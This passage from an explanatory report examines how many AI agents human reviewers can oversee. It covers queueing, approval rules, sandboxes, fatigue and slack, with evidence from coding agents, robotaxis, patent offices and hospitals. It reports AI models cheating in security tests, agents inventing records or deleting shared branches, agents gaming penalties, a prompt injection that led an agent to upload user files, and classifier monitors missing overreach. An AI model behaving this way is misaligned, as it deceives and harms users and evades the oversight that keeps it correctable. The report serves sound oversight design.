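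Rework also lengthens queues by making the workload less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person reviews the draft in half an hour, and 15% of drafts come back for repairs that take more than two hours on average. The mean time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 with it, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. The lower mean outweighs the greater variability only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that a company that records only the average review time can see it improve while customers wait longer.

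Longer reviews reduce rework, but each added minute reduces it less than the one before. The model assumes that the first minutes catch the easiest errors and that some errors would survive any amount of checking. Past some point, the extra review time therefore exceeds the rework time it saves. A company can find that point only by tracking which reviewed cases later return for rework.

### Spans that people manage in practice

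Researchers still need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably, with few errors and without excessive fatigue, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). They expect the number to depend on the goal, the field and how much harm a mistake would do. The available figures show how many agents or vehicles people oversee now, but give little information on how well they do it.

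Software developers provide the most direct evidence on AI agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at one research organization who had all run several coding sessions at once. Most worked with two to four sessions, and the most common setup was three, which 8 of the 14 reported. The most sessions each developer had ever run ranged from three to eight. One developer also described a cloud-based workflow that handed out small, isolated issues to 20 sessions.

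By the span formula, a developer fully occupied by three sessions spends about 100 of 300 careful minutes on each, compared with 24 minutes per agent in the base case. That fits the developers' descriptions of the work, including one from a developer who ran five or six sessions and was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent. The exceptional case of 20 sessions also fits, since small, separate tasks should each need less attention.

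The developers may have run more agents than a person can supervise well, because some missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and some lost track of which session was doing what. But the figures may also understate what is possible. The developers were tracking the work with terminal windows and notes, and in a later experiment a purpose-built dashboard let participants supervise about one more agent at peak. The study of the developers covered 14 volunteers from one organization, so it is a guide to current practice among enthusiasts.

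Driverless cars have much wider spans. Their software drives, and remote staff help when it cannot interpret something, such as an unusual road closure. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. The Chinese operator Pony.ai has moved from one remote safety worker per 20 cars to one per 30, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the American company Waymo, reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

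These ratios are not strictly comparable. The Chinese rule set a minimum number of staff, regardless of how much help the cars needed. Waymo's figure counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, so the number of moving cars per person is lower. Waymo's staff also answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, so their work closely resembles that of a reviewer who handles escalations.

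Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the load. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so the average ride gets less than 1.8 minutes of human help. It probably gets a good deal less, because staff who respond within seconds must be free part of the time.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven American driverless-vehicle companies he wrote to refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency "varies". Its answer also gives no internal policy on the ratio of staff to vehicles, though the letter had asked for any such policy. Without the number of requests and the time each takes, nobody outside these companies can calculate the staff's utilization. A ratio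 of 1 staff member to 43 cars could mean that the cars rarely need help or that the staff are overstretched.

A ratio also doesn't measure the quality of the help. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The cars also have a way to limit the damage from a slow answer. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull safely off the road if nobody responds, which is the physical equivalent of Besanson's refusal by default. An agent that has already sent an email or a payment has no comparable safe stop. A company whose agents lack one should be wary of copying the ratio.

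### Whether spans will keep widening

The span formula suggests that one person could oversee more and more agents if the agents improve and tools make review quicker. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, uses an economic model of managers and their teams to show how this growth could level off. The model splits the time a manager spends on each subordinate into two parts. AI can shrink the routine part, such as collecting updates, almost to nothing. The other part is a floor, f, the time needed for consequential decisions that the manager still has to make. Because of this floor, the span approaches 1/f as AI improves, rather than rising without limit.

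In the base case each agent takes 24 minutes of a reviewer's day. Suppose that 6 of those minutes go to decisions that only a person can make, such as whether to accuse a customer of fraud. If better tools halve the other 18 minutes, the span rises from 12.5 agents to 20. If they cut those 18 minutes by nine-tenths, it rises to 38. Even perfect tools could not raise it above 50, because each agent would still take 6 of the reviewer's 300 minutes.

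The limit arises only if the floor applies to each agent. A fixed duty for the whole group, such as a half-hour daily meeting, would cut the reviewer's time from 300 minutes to 270, but the span would still grow as each agent needed less attention.

Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it. Farach's model describes human managers and human workers, and Farach says applying it to someone who supervises AI agents would need a separate test. There is some evidence that certain decisions stay hard for AI. In a benchmark that Farach cites, AI models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. But people may not always have to make the decisions that AI models get wrong today, and Farach does not use these figures to estimate f.

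The size of the floor also depends on why it exists. Farach mentions missing information, differences in judgment and accountability as possible reasons. Small experiments can supply the missing information. If an agent can try two versions of a reply on a few customers and compare the results, nobody has to decide between them in advance. Accountability is different because a better model does not remove a legal or company requirement that a named person decide.

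Other economic models are less specific about oversight. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) derive conditions under which AI makes a flatter organization with wider spans of control the cheapest choice. Their model does not describe how exceptional problems reach a manager, so a designer cannot use it to work out whether the manager would have time to handle them.

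### The need for review depends on the model

Two companies with the same number of agents doing the same tasks may need different amounts of review if their agents run on different models. Every model the AI Security Institute tested for cheating tried to cheat, some more often than others.

In the institute's cybersecurity tests, cheating meant taking a banned or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could explain a gap of one or two points, but probably not the five-point gap between the highest and lowest rates.

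These figures are the shares of test runs in which a model broke the rules, so a company cannot use them in the load formula in place of the 6 escalations per agent. The test scenarios may also be more likely to prompt cheating than a customer's question about a late parcel. More cheating can even mean fewer escalations, because an agent that invents a tracking record to close a case does not pass that case to a person. A model that cheats often could therefore produce a short queue and low utilization while leaving more work that needs checking.

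The rates affect how many settled cases the retailer should sample, because rarer cheating takes a larger sample to detect. If an agent cheated in 10% of cases and reviewers always recognized it, a random sample of 29 cases would have a 95% chance of catching at least one example. At 1%, the same chance would require 299 cases, which at 4 minutes each would take about 1,200 minutes, or 40% of the team's daily capacity. So a better model leaves fewer errors to correct, but confirming that it is better takes more review. The retailer could spread that sample over several weeks, but it would need to start again whenever it changed the model, because neither the old sample nor the old escalation count would apply to the new one.

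## Deciding which actions need a person

The retailer wrote the rules that make each of its agents escalate 6 cases a day, and different rules would change that number. Before reorganizing the agents or hiring reviewers, a designer can therefore ask which of these cases need a person.

### Three groups of actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple approval gate. Software first compares a proposed action with a list of forbidden actions and blocks any match. It then compares the action with a list of allowed ones and lets any match proceed. Because the prohibitions come first, a broad permission cannot override them. Any action that matches neither list goes to a person, so a type of action that nobody foresaw gets a review even if the agent detects nothing unusual in it.

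Four properties help decide which list an action belongs on. Reversibility is how easily the company can undo the action. Reach, which engineers often call blast radius, is how many people or systems a mistake would affect. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores reach on three levels, from a single user to a team to the whole enterprise or the public. Novelty is how little experience the company has with such cases. The stakes are what the company would lose if the action were wrong. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and involve people only when an action is irreversible, external, novel or high-impact, or when confidence is low.

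*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring companies against agents' mistakes, scores actions by how irreversible they are. Reading data scores 0, changing a file with saved earlier versions 0.10, changing a file without them 0.60, sending an email 0.80, making a payment 0.90, and permanently deleting something 1. These scores are judgments, and the proposal has companies override them where backups or logs make an action easier to undo.

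The retailer can leave a $25 refund to an agent because a mistake would cost little, even though payments are hard to reverse. If the retailer considered only reversibility, it would have to send every refund to a person, however small.

The same tool can also belong in more than one group. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns a risk level to the whole command because deleting a few selected records is less dangerous than deleting all of them. Rules therefore need to be more specific than "agents may use the payment system." Software can check a rule such as "agents may refund up to $40 on an order that arrived late."

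| Proposed action | Main consideration | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or draft a reply | Changes nothing outside the department | Allowed by rule |
| Refund $25 for a late parcel | Hard to undo, but cheap and familiar | Allowed by rule |
| Refund $600, or reject a claim as fraud | Costly if wrong | Decided by a person |
| Answer the first complaints about a new product | Nobody knows yet what tends to go wrong | Decided by a person |
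| Email all customers about a recall | Reaches everyone, and nobody can unsend it | Decided by a person |
| Delete the customer database, or change an agent's own permissions | Causes irreversible harm, or weakens every other limit | Forbidden |

Some harms are too large to correct afterward. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a company must make it impossible for an agent to cause any harm that is irreversible and exceeds what the company is willing to bear. The company can either deny the agent permission or route the action through a separate process that no agent runs.

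A penalty in the agent's score cannot replace such a prohibition, as Besanson shows with a small calculation. Suppose that a shortcut earns the agent G when it goes well and costs it M when it causes a violation, which happens with probability ε. The expected gain is

(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is positive whenever ε is below G / (G + M). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, an agent that maximizes its score still takes the shortcut if the chance of a violation is below about one in a thousand. A larger penalty lowers that limit without removing it. Besanson would therefore enforce prohibitions in software outside the model, as Zhu would. The AI company Anthropic does something similar in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's deny rules block an action even in the mode that skips approvals.

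Sorting actions one by one misses combinations. An agent that may refund up to $40 could pay the same customer $39 five times. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that several agents can together carry out an action that none could perform alone, for instance if one retrieves data and others process and send it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the current request to earlier steps and shows their combined consequence. The retailer also needs limits on totals, such as $100 per customer per month across all agents.

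### Where to set the limit

For losses that a company can express in money, a review is worth its cost when

p × q × L > t × w.

Reviewing an action is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. That expected loss is the probability that the action is wrong, times the probability that the reviewer catches the error, times the loss if nobody does. Suppose a retailer requires review of refunds above $40, and a wrong refund loses the full amount. If 5% of proposed refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, and a 4-minute review costs $3, then a review pays for itself only on refunds above 3 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $75, so the retailer's limit is too low.

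When a queue builds up, w rises above the reviewers' wage, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. The formula also works poorly for injuries, false accusations and other harms that the retailer cannot simply pay for.

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum review load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the cases that need a person exceed it, the organization delays work, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers, rather than raising the limit until the queue fits.

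### Writing goals that answer questions in advance

Many questions from agents are not requests for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being a stretch of work between two human inputs. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), and to get a password or other access (12%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval. Stops over choices, vague requests and access make up 60% of the total, and a better brief could have prevented many of them. Claude itself classified the reasons. The work was mostly programming, so the shares may be quite different in customer service.

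A vague goal can also lead an agent to act when it should have asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of code. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

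A useful goal specifies what the agent may touch, how to choose between acceptable outcomes, and when to stop. "Resolve this complaint" specifies none of these. A retailer could instead write: "Close this claim within two days. Offer a replacement if the item is in stock and a refund if it isn't. Spend at most $40, change only this order, and escalate if the customer mentions an injury." The agent can then choose the remedy without asking and refer the unusual case to a person.

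Telling agents about the limits in advance also prevents them from proposing actions that the software will block or escalate. Besanson suggests that when a queue is saturated, halving escalations this way can help more than adding reviewers. For the retailer, cutting escalations from 6 per agent to 3 would lower utilization from 160% to 80%. The software still has to check each action, because an agent can misjudge whether a limit applies.

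The instruction "use your judgment and do not ask" might halve the escalations too, but it would leave the same questions unsettled.

### Removed load and hidden load

A company removes review load when it changes the work so that an unreviewed mistake can do less harm. If it stops sending questions to a person while the risk stays the same, it has only hidden the load. The review queue gets shorter in both cases, so the designer has to compare the harm an agent could do without review before and after the change.

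Suppose that 400 of the retailer's 1,200 daily escalations are refunds between $40 and $100, averaging $70. Raising the limit to $100 cuts the measured utilization from 160% to 107%. If 5% of these refunds are wrong, the retailer risks losing $1,400 a day. Reviewing them would cost $1,200 and, at an 80% catch rate, prevent $1,120 of the loss, so the retailer could reasonably decide not to review them. But if it raises the limit only because the queue is long, it hides the load without checking whether the cases need review. Exempting the same number of $2,000 refunds would shorten the queue just as much while putting far more money at risk.

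Users of coding agents often hide load this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips approvals.

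*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Without automatic approval, users sometimes faced hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample includes only accidents, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to one.

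Software can also use past approvals to decide which requests to stop showing reviewers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the system could start approving them automatically. That is sensible for web searches, but if reviewers approve refunds without reading them, the system will learn to approve refunds automatically even when they need review.

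A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach, is a clearer case of removal. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, the agent could read files, write inside its own workspace and reach no network by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. Those prompts had become largely unnecessary because the agent could no longer do much damage outside the workspace. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex similarly approves operations inside the sandbox and asks a person only when one would cross the boundary.

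A sandbox can safely replace small reviews only if its boundary is sound. Anthropic describes a sandbox in another product, Claude Cowork, that allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product needed it. Hidden instructions in a malicious file then led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic concluded that each address a sandbox allows gives the agent every capability available at that address. The isolation also kept out the customers' security software, so administrators could no longer see what the agent was doing. A company that uses a sandbox replaces many small reviews with a careful review of the boundary, which it has to repeat when the boundary changes.

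The 84% figure would not apply to the refund department, because a customer-service agent has to send messages and money to real people, while a programmer's agent can do most of its work on a copy. The retailer's agent could draft replies and analyze claims in a sandbox, but it could not pay refunds there.

Making actions reversible can postpone review instead of removing it. Claude Code's automatic mode lets an agent edit files within a project without prior review, because people can review the changes later. This saves time if one later review covers many edits. If nobody reviews the edits while they can still be undone, it saves no more than raising the limit on what agents may do without approval.

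### A model of reviewers who tire

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make an organization less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this possibility with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Most were hard to judge, including 54 that were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 that were disguised or adversarial, such as an encoded command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous.

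Turan also had language models play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were models, the result is weak evidence of how much people would disagree. But it illustrates that a company has to decide how much risk it tolerates before it can say whether its limits are right.

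A guard made up of fixed rules and a language model then scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. To stop every dangerous action in these cases, the guard had to escalate practically every safe one too. Using a stronger model improved the guard only slightly. If the reviewer were perfect and false alarms did little harm, the best policy would be to escalate almost everything.

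Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The probability that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 catches everything in the first 50 cases, 80% at the sixtieth case, and 20% from the ninetieth onward. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

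| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while escalating too many uses up the reviewer's attention on safe actions before some of the dangerous ones arrive. With a reviewer capacity of 50, escalating all 125 actions lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, compared with 22% when the guard escalates 72% of the actions.

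Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to observations of people, and acknowledges that the advantage of a middle rate follows directly from it. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers during a break. The 72% figure is not a target for other organizations, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, whereas Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. With so few dangerous actions, the best escalation rate would probably be much lower, provided that the guard could identify them.

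### How carefully people review in practice

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

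The decline fits Turan's assumption that attention wears down, but even when fresh, these testers caught less than the 20% of dangerous actions that Turan assumes for the most exhausted reviewer. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the smallest refund worth reviewing rises from $75 to about $440. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, a company that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of errors should have evidence for it.

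In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. People may have stronger preferences about plans, but the contrast suggests that they engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. The retailer could therefore ask a reviewer to approve a proposed settlement as a whole, instead of the refund, the replacement and the apology separately.

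Reviewers of finished work show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code changes written by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people reviewing code from GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewing code from Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more approving. Better code could explain part of the rise, but the paper's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments points more toward habit.

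Some experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Watching in this way depends on noticing problems in time, and Anthropic expects it to work much less well for people who run several agents.

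### Letting a classifier approve

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic has a second model, a classifier, review actions in the user's place. This "auto mode" is now the default for interactive sessions in Claude Code. Reading files and editing within the project need no check. Most other actions go to a fast filter that errs toward blocking, and any actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons about the case. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

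One objection is that this moves the judgment to a classifier that itself needs checking. Besanson considers any check that relies on another language model "structurally suspect", because that model is unpredictable in the same way as the agent it is supposed to control. Reid and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can make the same errors as the systems they assess. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

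Human approval needs checking too, and often does worse. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment, and that rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so keeping them as a second check would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user.

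A classifier is also easier to test than a person. An engineer can run it on the same thousand cases after every change, and the testing effort does not grow with the number of actions it later classifies. People's work shifts from approving actions to building and maintaining the tests. This shift answers the objection only if the tests are good. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, and the retailer would learn little about refunds from a test set of programming commands.

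Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because another model graded the harm.

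Neither result shows that a classifier beats a careful person with enough time. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode was released, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. The retailer could likewise let a tested classifier approve $60 refunds and leave accusations of fraud to its reviewers, who would then have more than four minutes for each.

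## Reducing the load with slack

Slack is spare time, money or tolerance in a company's plans. It helps when reviewers can handle the average workload but not the peaks. It cannot fix the retailer's 160% utilization, because 450 cases would still join the backlog every day, however long the deadlines. The examples below therefore assume the retailer has already used clearer limits to cut daily escalations from 6 per agent to 3. Its 200 agents now escalate 600 cases a day, which puts its ten reviewers at 80% utilization.

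### Forms of slack and what they cost

| Form of slack | Effect on exceptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer deadlines | Rarer and less urgent | Customers wait longer |
| Cap on agents running at once | Fewer at busy times, and fewer agents repeating the same mistake | Less output at busy times |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Less urgent, because a late decision can still stop the action | Correct actions are late too |
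| Staged changes that can be undone | A late decision does less damage | Engineering work, storage, and agents waiting for each other |
| Spare budget | Rarer | More spending that no person checks |
| Reviewers below full use | Just as frequent, but each waits less | Wages for time that reviewers do not always need |

An agent that must close a claim within two days has to escalate if the courier takes three days to answer. With five days, it can wait for the reply. Longer deadlines also let reviewers spread out a peak. If 1,000 cases arrive on Monday and 500 on each of the other four days, a same-day deadline requires 14 reviewers on Monday. With a next-day deadline, ten are enough. They can finish 750 cases on Monday and the other 250 on Tuesday, along with Tuesday's 500, but a quarter of Monday's customers wait overnight.

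A cap on the number of agents makes claims wait for an agent instead of a reviewer. This is usually better, because a claim that no agent has started is easier to postpone than one where the replacement has shipped and the refund is pending. But if the retailer still handles the same claims by the end of the week, the cap evens out the reviewers' load but doesn't reduce it. Reid and colleagues also recommend capping the number of sub-agents and the resources they use, to limit the damage if they keep running after someone stops their orchestrator.

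A delay before an action takes effect gives reviewers more time to stop it. With ten reviewers at 95% utilization, extending Besanson's ten-minute hold to thirty minutes would cut the share of cases that time out from about 24% to about 2%. A hold can also help stop errors that nobody sent for review. If a faulty rule goes unnoticed for ten days, a one-day hold still leaves time to cancel the last day's refunds. A hold helps only if a person or a program checks for errors before it ends.

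Slack in a budget prevents exceptions that arise when agents reach a spending limit. If refunds for a product line average $10,000 a week with a standard deviation of $1,000, a $10,000 budget runs out in about half of all weeks, and the agents have to ask for more. A $12,000 budget runs out in about 2% of weeks. But with the larger budget, the retailer loses an early warning, because an extra $2,000 of undeserved refunds could go out in an average week before anyone hears of a problem.

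Keeping ten reviewers at 80% utilization leaves 600 minutes a day free, as much careful review time as two people can give. This slack keeps the average wait under a minute per case. Reviewers can use the free time to check about 150 of the cases that agents settled alone, as long as they put this work aside when an urgent case arrives.

### Staged changes and their limits

Staging lets an agent finish a task before its results become final. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages and other external actions. When the task ends, the software checks everything together and either releases or discards it all.

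This can catch problems that checking each action separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key. Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows of this kind. Without protection, all 45 violated a policy. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing the changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds. Tasks also finished about a quarter faster with Cordon, but this figure leaves out the time spent waiting for approval, which depends on how busy the reviewers are.

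Before an action runs, a company has to prepare to undo it, because the action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a deleted database, which nobody can restore unless the tool saved a copy first. Its tools save what a reversal would need before they act, and each comes with a script that performs the reversal. Emails and payments can't be reversed this way. An agent must wait to send either until the agents ahead of it have made their changes final, so less work happens in parallel. This would affect a customer-service department more than a programming team, because much of the department's output is messages and payments.

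*POLAR* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer the recovery steps before approval, so that the reviewer could judge whether a mistake would be easy to correct instead of relying on a label such as "reversible". But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo an effect outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an undo also cannot recover the computing and time already spent.

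### A rule for overload

The review load can sometimes exceed reviewers' capacity even with a generous margin. When it rises above the maximum that Reid and colleagues recommend, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

The retailer might set the budget at 270 minutes a day per reviewer, or 90% of the time each has for careful review. One morning a faulty update doubles escalations to 1,200 cases, which need 4,800 minutes of review against a total budget of 2,700. The system pauses 60 agents that handle loyalty points and other work that can wait, which holds back 360 cases. Three trained employees from another department raise the budget to 3,510 minutes, enough to cover the 3,360 minutes needed for the remaining 840 cases.

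Once engineers have fixed the update, the paused work returns and adds about 180 cases, or 720 minutes of review. The team normally has only 300 spare minutes a day, so catching up takes two to three days. Without that spare time, the team would never catch up.

Reid and colleagues list measures to watch: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, how often agents escalate, how often reviewers overrule them, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. A company needs more than one of these, because reviewers who hurry will keep the queue short but spend less time on each case. The rule also depends on agents escalating the cases they should.

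The retailer still has to choose the size of the budget. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, suggests using past records to plot each day's workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then keeping the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise. Naito would also cap total review time, at 100 hours a week for example, and carry unfinished cases over. This protects the depth of each review, but the backlog grows without limit if the average inflow exceeds the cap, so the retailer also has to slow its agents.

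### Patent examiners with less time

Evidence from the US Patent Office shows what reviewers do when they have less time. Examiners there must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. The office allots fewer hours per application to examiners at higher pay grades. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 19.7 hours and one at GS-14 gets 10.2. For artificial intelligence, one of the most complex, they get 45.1 and 23.4 hours.

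Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, collected data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions that reduced the hours allotted to each application. The patent office generally assigns applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were unlikely to get easier cases.

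An examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on how the analysis accounted for experience. At higher grades, examiners also appeared to search less for earlier inventions. A smaller share of their objections were for obviousness, which takes especially long to establish.

The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Among patents whose inventors also applied in Europe and Japan, those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved in both places than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The European and Japanese offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

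Promotion to the top grades brings lighter supervision, which could explain part of the effect. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, where the formal supervision stayed the same. Grant rates then tended to fall as examiners spent years at one grade, which suggests that they gradually learned to work within the shorter time. The evidence on searching is weaker because it relies on the share of cited documents that the examiner, rather than the applicant, supplied.

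The finding should also apply to people who review AI agents' work, since the likely cause is a reviewer's limited time. The size of the effect may differ, because a refund takes minutes to review and a patent takes hours. The direction of the errors may depend on which decision takes less effort. A refund reviewer who can approve with one click but has to write a reason for refusing is in much the same position as a patent examiner.

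### Hospitals near full occupancy

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, looked for a level of occupancy above which hospitals become less safe. They studied 82,280 patients with six high-risk conditions, including stroke and pneumonia, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. For each day of a patient's first week, they compared the risk of death with the highest occupancy the patient had experienced by then.

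The study found no clear effect on deaths below an occupancy threshold of 92.5% (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%), but the risk rose steeply above it. The study attributes 78 of the 4,247 deaths to occupancy above the threshold, or about one in seven deaths among the patients who experienced such high occupancy.

Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold as the point where a hospital has used up its buffers. Managers first arrange overtime, borrow staff and cancel planned admissions, while doctors and nurses work harder. When these options run out, staff cut corners and make more mistakes under stress. The discharge records show the deaths but not these steps, so the explanation is less certain than the statistical link. The threshold could also arise because full wards send healthier patients home early and keep the sicker ones, but a model that allowed for this gave almost the same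 threshold, 92.4%.

A company should not copy the 92.5% as a target for its reviewers, because the figure measures occupied beds and the threshold varies between hospitals. Medical Xpress' *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality, finds analysis* (2023) describes a University of Basel study of 102 Swiss hospitals, in which smaller hospitals reached their limit at much lower occupancy. Queueing theory would predict a similar pattern for reviewers, since one person working alone needs to keep a larger share of their time free than a team of ten with a shared queue.

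In the patent study, grant rates rose by a few points with each promotion, with no comparable threshold. This may be because examiners were already short of time at every grade, whereas hospitals could use overtime and other buffers before care suffered. If so, a review team with some slack might cope well with a moderate rise in load, while a team without any would get worse with every additional case.

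The hospital study also estimates that adding 1% more fully staffed capacity would cost these hospitals €30.4 million a year and save about 22 lives. Bringing in the extra staff only on days above the threshold would cost 43% less for the same reduction in deaths. This is a reason to keep trained reviewers on call rather than employ them all permanently, provided they are free on the days when the retailer needs them.

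### Whether slack survives competition

A retailer that takes ten days to pay refunds may lose customers to a rival that takes two. Idle capacity is also tempting to use. A manager who sees reviewers at 80% utilization could add 50 agents, which would raise utilization to 100%, and the queue would keep growing.

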